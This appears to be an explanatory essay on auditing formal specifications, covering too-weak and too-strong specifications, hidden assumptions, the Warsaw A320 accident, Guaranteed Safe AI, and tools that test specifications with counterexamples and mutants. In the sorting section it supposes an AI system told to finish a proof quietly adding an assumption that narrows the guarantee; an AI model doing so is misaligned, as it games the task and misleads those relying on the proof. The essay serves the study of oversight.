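# Human auditing of formal specifications: finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions

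## What a formal guarantee covers and what people must judge

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program or a piece of hardware meets its *specification*. The specification states, in a language precise enough for a machine to check, what the system must do or must never do. Testing tries only some inputs, but a proof covers every input the specification covers, including those nobody thought to try.

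The proof is a chain of small logical steps, often a very long one. People or programs may find it by any method, because a separate program, the *proof checker*, rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of the logic. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which people use to write such proofs, each contain a checker, and their designers try to keep the part that must be trusted small enough for experts to examine. A reader who trusts the checker need not trust the author of the proof, which is useful when the author is an AI system.

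A *formal guarantee* is a machine-checked proof that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. An *assumption* is something the proof takes as given, for instance that the processor executes its instructions as the manual describes, or that nobody unplugs a sensor. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. It includes the assumptions, the checker, the axioms of the checker's logic, and usually the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). A reader who wants the guarantee to mean that the system does what people want must also trust the specification, since the proof shows only that the system meets it.

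Engineers call checking a system against its specification *verification*, and checking the specification against what people want *validation*. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) summarize verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called designing an engine that meets the specification the "correctness problem", and whether it is the engine we would like to have the "pleasantness problem". He wanted the specification to act as a firewall between the two, separating symbol manipulation from psychology and experiment. Michael Jackson quotes and attacks Dijkstra's passage in *Engineering and Software Engineering*.

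Jackson thinks the firewall fails for any system that acts on the physical world, because the software and the things around it affect each other too closely for a specification to separate them cleanly. Even readers who only partly agree with him can accept that nobody can judge such a specification without also judging what it assumes about the surroundings. An *audit* is a person's examination of a specification and its assumptions to decide how far to rely on the guarantee.

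### A sorting program

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. That is, for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, the number at *i* is at most the number at *j*. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification. The condition is *vacuously true* of the empty list, because the list has no two positions that could violate it. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

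The specification is *too weak*: it accepts behaviour that people do not want. The empty list is a *counterexample to the specification*, a concrete case that the specification classifies differently from the people it serves. (In everyday verification a counterexample is a run in which the program violates the specification. Here the program complies and the specification is at fault.)

The usual repair adds a second condition, requiring that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. For the input [2,1,2], only [1,2,2] now qualifies. If the condition required only "the same elements", [1,2] would also qualify.

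Now suppose that somebody tidies the text and writes "strictly ascending", so that each number must be smaller than the next. The second condition requires two 2s in the output, but strictly ascending order does not allow equal numbers, so no output is acceptable. The specification has become *too strong* because it rejects behaviour that people want.

| Output for the input [2,1,2] | Ascending | Ascending, same elements the same number of times | Strictly ascending, same elements the same number of times |
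|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,2] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [2,1,2] | rejects | rejects | rejects |

One of these faults is easier to notice than the other. With "strictly ascending", every attempted proof fails because no program can satisfy the specification for every input, and someone eventually looks for the reason. With plain "ascending", the proof succeeds more easily than it should, and nothing prompts anyone to look. But a specification that is too strong can also go unnoticed. If the programmer, or an AI system told to get the proof done, adds the assumption that the input contains no repeated numbers, "strictly ascending" becomes provable, but the guarantee no longer covers [2,1,2] or any other list with repeated numbers. A reader who misses the extra line is relying on a *hidden assumption*, one that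 the guarantee depends on but its readers don't know about.

Even the repaired specification leaves a good deal open. It sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries one ordering after another until it hits the right one qualifies, although a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. And if the items are people, in order of age, two forty-year-olds may change places. One office will not care. Another office, which had already put its list in alphabetical order and wants ties to stay that way, will care very much. The same text is right for the first and too weak for the second, and a proof that the program meets it cannot distinguish between them. (Some theorists conclude that only the user can say whether a specification is right.)

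### The world and the machine

Sorting happens inside the computer, but many of the systems for which people most want guarantees act on something outside it. For those systems, people must judge more than the specification. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a vocabulary for this in the 1990s. Zave sums up their paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), by remarking that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing but the only thing.

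In their scheme a requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world: when somebody presses the button, the lift comes. A specification, S, is narrower. It mentions only what the machine and the world share, such as a switch that the machine can throw or a sensor that it can read. Facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, W, connect the two:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach W, S ⊢ R as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, instead of W, and distinguishes ⊢ from ordinary implication. The statement "W and S imply R" would be one more claim about the world and would need its own evidence. With ⊢, R must be deducible from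 W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. A hidden assumption is therefore anything the deduction needs that W omits.

Jackson's own example is a lift. The sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after its motor is switched off. Let S be the instruction to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor for the requested floor comes on. The car then stops 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears so that the car coasts for 10 inches, the program still meets S and the proof is still valid, but the car stops 1.75 inches above the floor. The calculation also leaves out the computer's reaction time. Any real specification has to allow for some, and the car keeps moving during it.

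A proof can show that the program meets S and that R follows from W and S. People must judge whether W is true and whether R is what people want, using whatever measurements and experience they have.

Some statements in W deserve more suspicion than others. *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde's survey of Jackson's ideas, separates natural laws, which always hold, from two kinds of assumption that may fail. A *domain hypothesis* states something assumed to be true of the world, for example that nobody uses a handbrake below minus 50 degrees. An *expectation* prescribes behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, for example that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. Expectations may need written procedures for people to follow. An auditor with limited time can skip the natural laws and start with the hypotheses and expectations.

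In van Lamsweerde's example of an automatic handbrake, the brake must release when engine speed rises, because the rise is taken as a sign that the driver wants to leave. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so the system will then release the brake of a standing car. An engineer who audited only the handbrake and its controller could miss this, so van Lamsweerde wants the investigation to include the air conditioning, even though it seems unrelated to brakes.

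### The Warsaw landing

Writers on requirements often cite a real case of the same mistake, the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The aircraft landed in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

Daniel Jackson explains the accident in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), using a view of requirements he credits to Michael Jackson. The A320 had an interlock to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. The software kept reverse thrust disabled unless it received pulses from turning wheels, on the assumption that turning wheels meant the aircraft was on the ground. On the wet runway, the tyres slid on a film of water, so the wheels did not turn and the software disabled reverse thrust, just as its specification required.

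The requirement R has two parts: reverse thrust is unavailable in the air and available on the runway. The specification S makes it available exactly while wheel pulses arrive. For S to satisfy R, we must assume that the wheels do not turn in the air and that they do turn on the runway. On this account, the second assumption was false in Warsaw, though a proof that the software met S would still have been sound.

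Daniel Jackson warns that his account is a simplification, and the Polish investigators' findings differ from it on the main technical point. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, reverse thrust and the ground spoilers (panels on the wing that destroy lift after landing) could not operate until the shock absorbers in both main landing gear legs were compressed. The wheel brakes depended on wheel rotation and needed a wheel speed equivalent to 72 knots. The aircraft touched down fast and banked to the right. Its right leg met the runway 770 metres from the threshold, and its left leg only at 1,525 metres, nine seconds later. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until then, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that.

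The lesson still holds after the correction, but the proxy for "on the ground" was compressed shock absorbers on both sides. For nine seconds the two conditions did not match, while the pilots, who believed that both legs were down, were trying to brake. The false assumption was only part of the cause. The crew flew about 20 knots above the recommended landing speed, with a tailwind beyond the permitted limit, and did not abandon the landing. The investigators also calculated that an aircraft at that speed on standing water needed more runway than Warsaw had, so a better ground sensor might not have saved the aircraft.

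It is unclear whether an audit would have caught the assumption. Daniel Jackson suggests that engineers might have examined it more carefully if they had written the critical property in terms of being on the ground. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about what reviewers notice. The available documents did not make the task easy either. When Peter Ladkin rewrote the A320 crew manual's description of braking in a formal notation, he found that the description was ambiguous and incomplete.

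### Why auditing has become a research aim

For most of the field's history, proofs took so much work that few people had many formal guarantees to judge. AI systems that write programs, specifications and proofs are changing that. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since 2024 to make formal modelling and proof much faster with the help of AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Nora Ammann argues that as machines do more of the proving, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that humans need to understand and audit these.

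Ammann opens with the claim that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her footnote gives a more modest example, in which one model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But her point about trust hardly depends on the exact rate. If machines find the proofs and a small checker tests them, most of what can still go wrong lies in what the proofs never covered. This concentrates the risk but does not necessarily reduce it, because agents that produce thousands of verified components also produce thousands of specifications, and somebody has to read them or decide not to.

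The thesis assigns this problem to a part of the programme on interaction between people and AI, which should develop six capabilities. *Elicitation* helps stakeholders state their goals and assumptions, including what they know but have never had to spell out. *Authoring* lets people and AI systems write models and specifications together, moving between informal intent and formal text. *Auditing* is meant to let people build "justified confidence" in specifications and assumptions by exposing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The other three concern oversight of fast-moving research, revision of plans and models, and monitoring of systems in operation.

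It makes sense to separate auditing from elicitation and authoring. Elicitation starts before a specification exists, and authoring ends once it does. An auditor starts from the finished text, may never have met the people who wrote it, and has to look for cases that would count against it. Ammann mentions a regulator who must decide whether to accept a vendor's safety case. Such a reader also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system the vendor is offering.

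The call for proposals that preceded the funding, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), made this distinction less clearly. It included one item on tools that help experts to "audit, review and edit" scientific and mathematical models, and another on ways to review proven guarantees alongside sample runs. The newer text applies auditing specifically to the specifications and assumptions on which a guarantee depends.

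Some parts of a specification are choices rather than facts. One of Ammann's examples is an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing. An auditor can establish which limit the proof guarantees and what it leaves out. Whether that limit is acceptable is for the people who would bear the risk to decide, and ARIA assigns the question of how to consult them to a different part of the programme.

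The thesis does not state how much confidence is justified or how to measure it. The 2025 call offered a total of £14.2 million for the interfaces and the software beneath them, and proposed to judge the interfaces by user reviews from the programme's other research teams. Such reviews can show whether people find a tool useful, but not whether people who use it catch more bad specifications. A pleasant interface might well make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Telling the two apart requires giving reviewers a mix of sound specifications and ones with known faults, then counting how many of each they judge to be faulty. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty specifications that a reviewer or tool recognises as faulty.

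## Arguments from theory about whether a specification can be shown right

Experimenters who measure a detection rate already know the right answers, but nobody knows them in advance for a specification newly written for a new system. Some theorists argue that the only way to get them is to ask people what they want.

### The regress

Suppose a colleague doubts the formal specification of the sorting program. If the specification's author compares it with a second formal specification, somebody has to check that one too. If she compares it with a paragraph of English, the comparison depends on reading and judgement, and the colleague may also doubt the paragraph. People can check a description only against another description, and the checking ends, if it ends at all, with what somebody has in mind.

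In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research (2026) bases a research agenda on the claim that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1,2,3,2,4]. One user wants [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another wants [1,3,4], which drops every repeated number. Both users word the request the same way, so the wording cannot show which result is wanted.

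Lahiri also writes that the intent "exists only in the user's head", but the user may not have formed a complete intent. Somebody who asks to remove duplicates may never have thought about which of the two results they want. When an auditor asks, the user has to decide, and until then there is no intent on that point for the specification to match.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that because a program is formal and the requirement behind it is informal, there must be a transition between them that is itself informal. They thought this self-evident and were distressed to learn that others disputed it. But their main objection to verification was that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing it, reusing it and proving it again in other ways, and that nobody would do this with thousands of lines of program proof.

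Their second logical objection has become more pressing. They argued that a proof that a program agrees with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, engineers change the program with the specification in view, and change the specification when the program fails. An AI system that writes both can make the problem worse. If it takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy" and writes both accordingly, the proof will succeed, and the user who wanted [1,3,4] will have a formal guarantee of the wrong behaviour.

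The regress rules out a proof that a specification matches what people want, but there can still be evidence that it does. Some descriptions are probably much easier to judge than others. Most people can see that [1,2] is the wrong result of sorting [2,1,2], but a formula that accepts [1,2] may look fine to them. It therefore helps if an auditor ends the series of descriptions at something the user can judge reliably. Experiments are needed to measure how well people read specifications.

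The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program is a causal model of that structure, and deduction cannot settle how a physical thing will behave. He concluded that completely reliable program verification is impossible even in theory.

Peter Ladkin thinks this can be refuted in a few lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with some specification S, and in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) points out that S might be logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets that specification, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin is right that verification is therefore possible, but his specification rules nothing out. If S includes something useful about a real machine, the proof needs premises about the hardware, and those need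 physical evidence. Engineers who put the hardware in the trusted base accept Fetzer's premise but avoid his conclusion by claiming only that the program will meet S if the hardware behaves as they assume.

### Are specifications short?

People have to judge the specification anyway, and the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro hope that they will have to judge nothing else. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose letting AI systems discover the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but checking one is quick, and they mention a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python. Even a superintelligent machine cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker. People would still write the specification, with AI helping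 them make sure that nothing they want is missing.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues from the labor that verification takes. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. As of 2009, its verification had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. (seL4 is also evidence against the prediction by De Millo and colleagues that no verifier would ever report success on a real-life program.) Kleppmann expects that if AI takes over the proving, the difficulty will move to the specification. He grants that reading and writing specifications takes expertise and careful thought, but says that writing one is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. He thinks programmers will eventually look at AI-written code no more than they now look at the machine code from a compiler.

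This is a strong argument about effort, but it compares the specification with the proof, and the person relying on the guarantee needs to know whether the specification is easier to judge than the program. Even a specification as long as the whole seL4 program would be 23 times shorter than the proof.

De Millo and colleagues reply that the specification of an algorithm is concise and may stay the same for centuries, while the specification of a working system is often about as large as the system and changes from day to day. They cite the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. A better notation might tidy such a specification, but it could not remove the 3,000 decisions. How much a person must read therefore depends on the system, so the optimists are right about sorting but probably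 wrong about a payroll.

Some specifications are short because they rely on a word that is hard to define. Tegmark and Omohundro think it "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That wording doesn't settle whether a stolen password is valid, or whether somebody who reads the computer's memory through a hardware flaw has gained access. They also repeat the story that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A system that demanded that code before every launch would have met a specification of the kind they describe.

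### Pollack's two questions

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) sets out what a person must read before believing such a proof. Suppose somebody hands over computer files said to contain a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Pollack asks separately whether the files contain a correct derivation in the stated logic and whether the derived formula means Fermat's last theorem.

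A machine can check whether a formal proof is valid, and sceptics can repeat the check with a simple checker of their own. Pollack made this point in reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. He agreed that belief in mathematics is a social achievement, but argued that independent checking lets a community test a formal proof even when nobody can read it. Whether the formal statement matches its intended meaning is beyond a machine to check, because the intended meaning is informal.

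A reader checking whether a specification is right can skip the intermediate results, but needs to read the formal statement, the outstanding assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. These definitions can hide faults. For example, a specification of sorting may consist of the single line "the output is an ascending permutation of the input". If the file defines "permutation" as "having the same elements", however often each occurs, the specification accepts [1,2] as a result of sorting [2,1,2], and a reader who checks only that line will miss the fault.

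Pollack considers this work no harder than the corresponding part of believing a proof in a journal. He also imagines a distant future in which mathematicians have agreed on formal definitions of all the basic notions, so that new statements raise no new doubts about their meaning. That is plausible for "natural number", because everybody uses the notion and many people would notice an error in its definition, but the definitions in a railway payroll have no such community to check them.

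The text on the screen can also mislead a reader. The checker works on an internal form of the statement, a tree of symbols, which other software turns into the displayed text. Pollack warns that if readers do not understand how the two are related, they cannot believe anything the checker reports, however trustworthy its core. For example, some proof tools let users invent their own notation, and a user could have the relation "at most" displayed as "<". The screen would then show a theorem about strictly ascending lists, while the theorem proved is about ascending ones. The checker would have made no mistake, and running another checker on the same internal form would give the same result.

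Pollack's remedy is an official notation that the software can both print and read. A reader can then enter the displayed text back into the software and check whether it produces the same internal form. This catches the "<" trick but not a bad definition of "permutation".

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined Dalrymple, Skalse, Ammann and others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes a general scheme for AI systems that act in the world. The paper divides the scheme into three parts and grades possible versions of each by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The safety guarantee may be a proof, or a bound on the probability that the system violates its safety specification.

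| Part | What it contains | What people would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world | At level 3 of 5, experts in the subject audit the whole model |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | At level 5 of 7, AI writes the specification in parts and people audit every part |
| Verifier | The means of producing the guarantee, such as a proof | The code of a small checker, a few hundred lines; they need not understand the proof |

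In the Zave–Jackson scheme, the world model corresponds to W. The safety specification is closer to the requirement R than to S, because it concerns outcomes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues see a political advantage in writing down both the world model and the safety specification, because regulators and outsiders can then challenge them.

Auditing each part of a specification separately is not enough, because the parts can conflict. An auditor who reads "strictly ascending" and "the same elements, each the same number of times" on their own could approve both and miss the conflict.

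Critics have concentrated on the world model. They argue that proofs are about symbols, and that biology has no complete set of rules from which to derive what a new molecule will do to a human body. Even with such rules, somebody would have to measure the body's state in enough detail to apply them. And a proof about a machine's design gives no assurance about the physical machine until somebody has established that the two match. The first two difficulties apply directly to one of the applications in the proposal, an AI system that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that its risk of harmful use is below some bound. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic presumably depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

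The easiest option they suggest is to prove less, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make *certain* pathogens. This requires far less biology, but the guarantee protects people only from the pathogens on the list, and somebody has to judge whether the list is long enough.

Their more general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it is the best reason to want a world model that people can audit. They also want the model to carry its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, so a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

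(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, the result is about 90 per cent if ε is one in 10,000 and about 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000. The proof is the same in both cases. Only ε differs, and somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but people might not be able to read such a model. They accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability, and propose listing a range of actions each person might take and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. Such a list is easy to read, but if it is too narrow, it hides the assumption that people will do nothing else. If it allows pedestrians to jump in front of a car at any moment, no moving car can meet the requirement.

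Omohundro and Tegmark give a more ambitious answer based on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms (every structure that fits them) can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, Omohundro and Tegmark conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find that way. On this view, every safe system has a proof of safety, and engineers should design systems so that they can find that proof.

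The argument works for a computer whose every state and transition the axioms describe, but not for a lift. Suppose the engineers forget to write down how far the car coasts after the motor stops. Then there is no proof that the car stops level with the floor, because the axioms also fit an imaginary lift that coasts for ten feet. The real lift may still be perfectly safe. A missing proof can mean that the system is unsafe or only that W is incomplete, and we can't use the theorem to tell which, or to check whether the axioms people did write down are true.

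### Counterexamples and failed searches

People can prove some specifications wrong even if nobody can prove one right. Lahiri gives the example of a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements. This one case is enough for anyone who wants the common elements to reject the specification, however many other cases it gets right. The fix is to require that an element be in the result *if and only if* it occurs in both lists.

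A counterexample has this force only if the person judges the case correctly. The user who wanted duplicates removed may reject [1,2,3,4] one day and prefer it the next. The tool must also display the case correctly, which is the concern Pollack raised. But a single case is small enough for someone to recheck.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because it supports a specification only as far as the search was likely to find a fault if one existed. For example, the "strictly ascending" specification wrongly rejects every output for a list with repeated numbers. A tester might try it on 1,000 random lists with their correctly sorted outputs. If each list has five numbers between 1 and a million, the chance that any list contains a repeat is about 1 per cent, so the tester will almost certainly miss the fault and learn almost nothing. If the numbers lie between 1 and 3,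 every list of five must contain a repeat, and the first test exposes the fault.

Checking every small input can still miss a flaw in a specification. There are only 40 lists of up to three numbers from 1 to 3, and a patient person could judge the right sorted output for all of them. This would expose the mistake of requiring "strictly ascending" output, which rules out repeated numbers. It would never reveal that the specification lets two forty-year-olds change places when a list of people is sorted by age, because equal numbers can't be told apart. An auditor would have to think of testing lists of people to find this.

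Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against trusting AI systems on the basis of testing. Testers can miss serious faults, and users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months. The same objection applies when people search a specification or a world model for faults and find none.

"Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence", write Tegmark and Omohundro. Taken literally this is too strong, since a search that would very probably have found a fault and did not is good evidence that the fault is absent. To use such evidence, an auditor needs an estimate of the search's detection rate. (Turning it into a degree of confidence takes a further calculation.)

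## Tests of tools that probe a specification with examples

Several research groups have built tools that automatically test a specification on concrete cases, and have measured what the tools catch. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, defined two measures for scoring a specification this way. Both need a set of tests that each pair an input with an output known to be correct.

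The first measure is acceptance: the specification should accept every one of these pairs. For the second, a tool alters the right outputs to produce wrong ones (mutants) and counts how many the specification rejects:

rejection score = mutants rejected ÷ mutants tried

A specification needs to do well on both acceptance and rejection, since one that accepts everything passes on acceptance but has a rejection score of 0, while one that rejects everything has a rejection score of 1 but fails on acceptance. Neither measure involves the program, so an engineer can compute both before the program exists.

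Take the input [3,1,2], whose right output is [1,2,3], and five mutants of that output:

| Output for the input [3,1,2] | Ascending | Same elements, each the same number of times | Both conditions | Same elements, but strictly ascending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] (right) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2] | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
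| [1,2,2] | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1,3,2] | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [3,2,1] | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Rejection score | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The full specification correctly scores higher than either of its halves. But "strictly ascending" also gets full marks, although it is too strong, because the only test contains no repeated number. Adding the input [2,1,2] with the output [1,2,2] would reveal this error.

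The choice of mutants matters just as much. If the tool had tried only [1,3,2] and [3,2,1], plain "ascending" would have scored 2 out of 2. Lahiri's prototype has the opposite problem. It alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random number, never by reordering it. A specification that requires only the same elements in any order therefore rejects every mutant and gets a full score, even though it would accept an unsorted list.

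### Specifications that a computer cannot run

A computer can check these sorting specifications by running them, since a short list has few pairs of positions. Other specifications use *quantifiers*, the phrases "for every" and "there exists", over an unlimited range, and no program can try every value in such a range. For example, GPT-4's specification of the elements two lists share requires that for every whole number *x*, if *x* is in the result, then *x* appears at some position in each list.

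Lahiri gets round this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each test, his tool keeps the specification but replaces the body of the program with the test itself. It assumes that the two lists are [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], and sets the result to [4,5]. Dafny then tries to prove the specification using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a set of formulas true. Anything in the result must equal 4 or 5, so the solver only has to find those two numbers in both lists instead of going through all the whole numbers. For a mutant, the tool changes the result, say to [6], and the proof should fail.

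Counting a failed proof as a rejection is risky, because a verifier may fail to prove something true. Lahiri therefore tries mutants only on specifications that the verifier has already proved for all the right outputs. He conjectures that a proof about [4] needs much the same reasoning as one about [4,5], so a failure means the specification rejects the mutant. Where the conjecture is wrong, the tool counts an accepted mutant as rejected, and the specification looks stronger than it is.

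Lahiri could check only 64 of the 153 specifications in his dataset, partly because the prototype misread some Dafny files and partly because some proofs that look simple are hard for the solver. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the solver must apply the definition to every possible divisor up to 96.

GPT-4 wrote most of these specifications in an earlier project, whose researchers read each one and labelled it wrong, weak or strong. The scores mostly agreed with the labels. With a few exceptions, strong specifications scored above 0.66 and weak ones scored below it.

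At least three "strong" specifications were too weak. The one for finding common elements scored 0.6 because it accepts [4] and [5] as well as [4,5]. The one for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list required only that no difference exceed the result, so a result of one million would usually satisfy it. The one for removing one list's elements from another accepted an empty result. All three rule out some errors but omit something the output must achieve, as "ascending" does.

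Three other specifications labeled "strong" failed on acceptance because the tests contained copying mistakes. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. Lahiri found these mistakes by investigating the disagreement, a step that automatic scoring leaves out. The study gives no detection rate, and one would be hard to calculate because the human labels that would serve as the right answers were partly wrong.

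### Natural mistakes and planted ones

Dropping an element from a list is a crude imitation of a programmer's mistake. In his 2026 article, Lahiri writes that mutants need to reflect the errors that people, and increasingly AI systems, make. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had already compared crude mutants with more realistic ones, using faulty programs instead of faulty outputs.

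The researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 to solve each of 164 Python exercises 200 times, and kept the distinct solutions that failed a test as examples of natural mistakes. They then asked it for 200 more solutions with a deliberate error. GPT-4 and two other models wrote *postconditions*, statements that must hold of the result whenever the program finishes, for the same exercises. The researchers counted how many of the faulty programs each postcondition rejected.

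| What the prompt asked GPT-4 for | Postconditions that accepted all the right outputs | Average share of all faulty programs that these rejected | Average share of natural mistakes that these rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full postcondition | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| A simple one, covering one aspect | 77% | 52% | 40% |

Natural mistakes were harder to catch than deliberate ones, so a score based on deliberate mistakes overstates how well a specification catches natural ones. The gap was widest for the least demanding postconditions. The researchers read 900 postconditions, and nearly half checked the type of the result, for instance that it was a whole number. On average, postconditions with such a check rejected 27 per cent of all the faulty programs but only 14 per cent of the natural mistakes. The table also shows that less demanding postconditions are more often correct but catch fewer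 faulty programs.

Endres and colleagues also checked their tests, an enlarged set averaging 775 per exercise. By reading the postconditions themselves, they found that the tests had wrongly passed only about 1 per cent of the 900. With the exercises' original, much smaller set, about 7 per cent of GPT-4's apparent successes would have been false.

For a more realistic trial, they used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with the faulty and repaired versions of each program. GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, wrote postconditions for the 840 functions involved in 525 of these bugs, mostly from the programmers' comments. A bug counted as caught if at least one postcondition passed every test on the repaired version and failed a test on the faulty one. In one case, the comment said that lines of text would be no wider than a given width. GPT-4 turned this into a postcondition,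 which the program violated.

Across both models and all prompts, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, about one in eight. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47. Daikon, an older tool that infers likely specifications from program runs, did much worse. The researchers tried it on 101 of the bugs, and it produced a postcondition that distinguished the two versions in only three cases. Two of those three postconditions were incorrect in general.

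One in eight is respectable for comments that nobody wrote with verification in mind. In GPT-4's best setting, 73 per cent of its postconditions compiled but only 39 per cent passed the tests on the repaired program, so nearly half of those that compiled rejected correct behaviour. A person looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version to compare against, and would have to sort the real alarms from the false ones.

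### Altering the specification

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) alters the specification and leaves the program unchanged. It starts with a program that a verifier has already proved correct, makes the specification slightly stricter, and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program also meets the stricter specification, and someone should ask whether the original ought to be that strict.

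Suppose the tool changes "at most" to "less than" in the specification of sorting. A correct sorting program does not meet this stricter specification, because some lists contain repeated numbers, so the proof fails and the tool discards the mutant. If the program instead always returns the empty list, it meets the stricter specification and the mutant survives, which is a hint that something is wrong.

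IronSpec mutates a specification by changing one operator or variable at a time. It first discards mutants that are no stricter than the original, since the old proof would cover them. Then it discards those that are vacuously true, and finally those for which the full proof fails. It groups the remaining mutants by logical strength and shows the engineer only the strictest in each group.

Goldweber and colleagues add two simpler aids. A sanity checker reads the text of the specification and warns the engineer if, for instance, no postcondition mentions the input. This catches a specification that says only "ascending". A *spec-testing proof* is a small proof that the specification accepts a particular correct output or rejects a particular incorrect one. If the proof fails, the engineer tries to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, the engineer has a definite counterexample to the specification.

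The group applied these techniques to six real systems with machine-checked proofs and found ten faults in their specifications, all of which the systems' developers confirmed. The sanity checker gave the first hint of five faults, spec-testing proofs of three, and mutation of two. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the specifications of the main encryption and decryption functions would have allowed a program that returns a single zero byte whatever the input. The library's code appeared to be correct.

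The most instructive faults were in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in the Ethereum network agree even if some are malicious. Its proof depends on a description of what attackers can do, which wrongly stopped them from reusing certain signatures they had received and wrongly let them send honest participants' signatures they had never received. When the researchers removed the restriction on reuse, the proof of safety failed, and they constructed a case in which the system would violate its safety property. These two mistakes and a third had cancelled each other out.

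Mutation produced 61 survivors, of which Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 to be false alarms. Many of the 61 came from small examples with planted faults. All 13 false alarms were among the 25 survivors from real systems, so about half the hints from real systems led to no fault directly. Even some of the false alarms were useful. Several QBFT survivors implied that the proof would still succeed with no attackers, which first made the researchers suspicious of the description of attackers.

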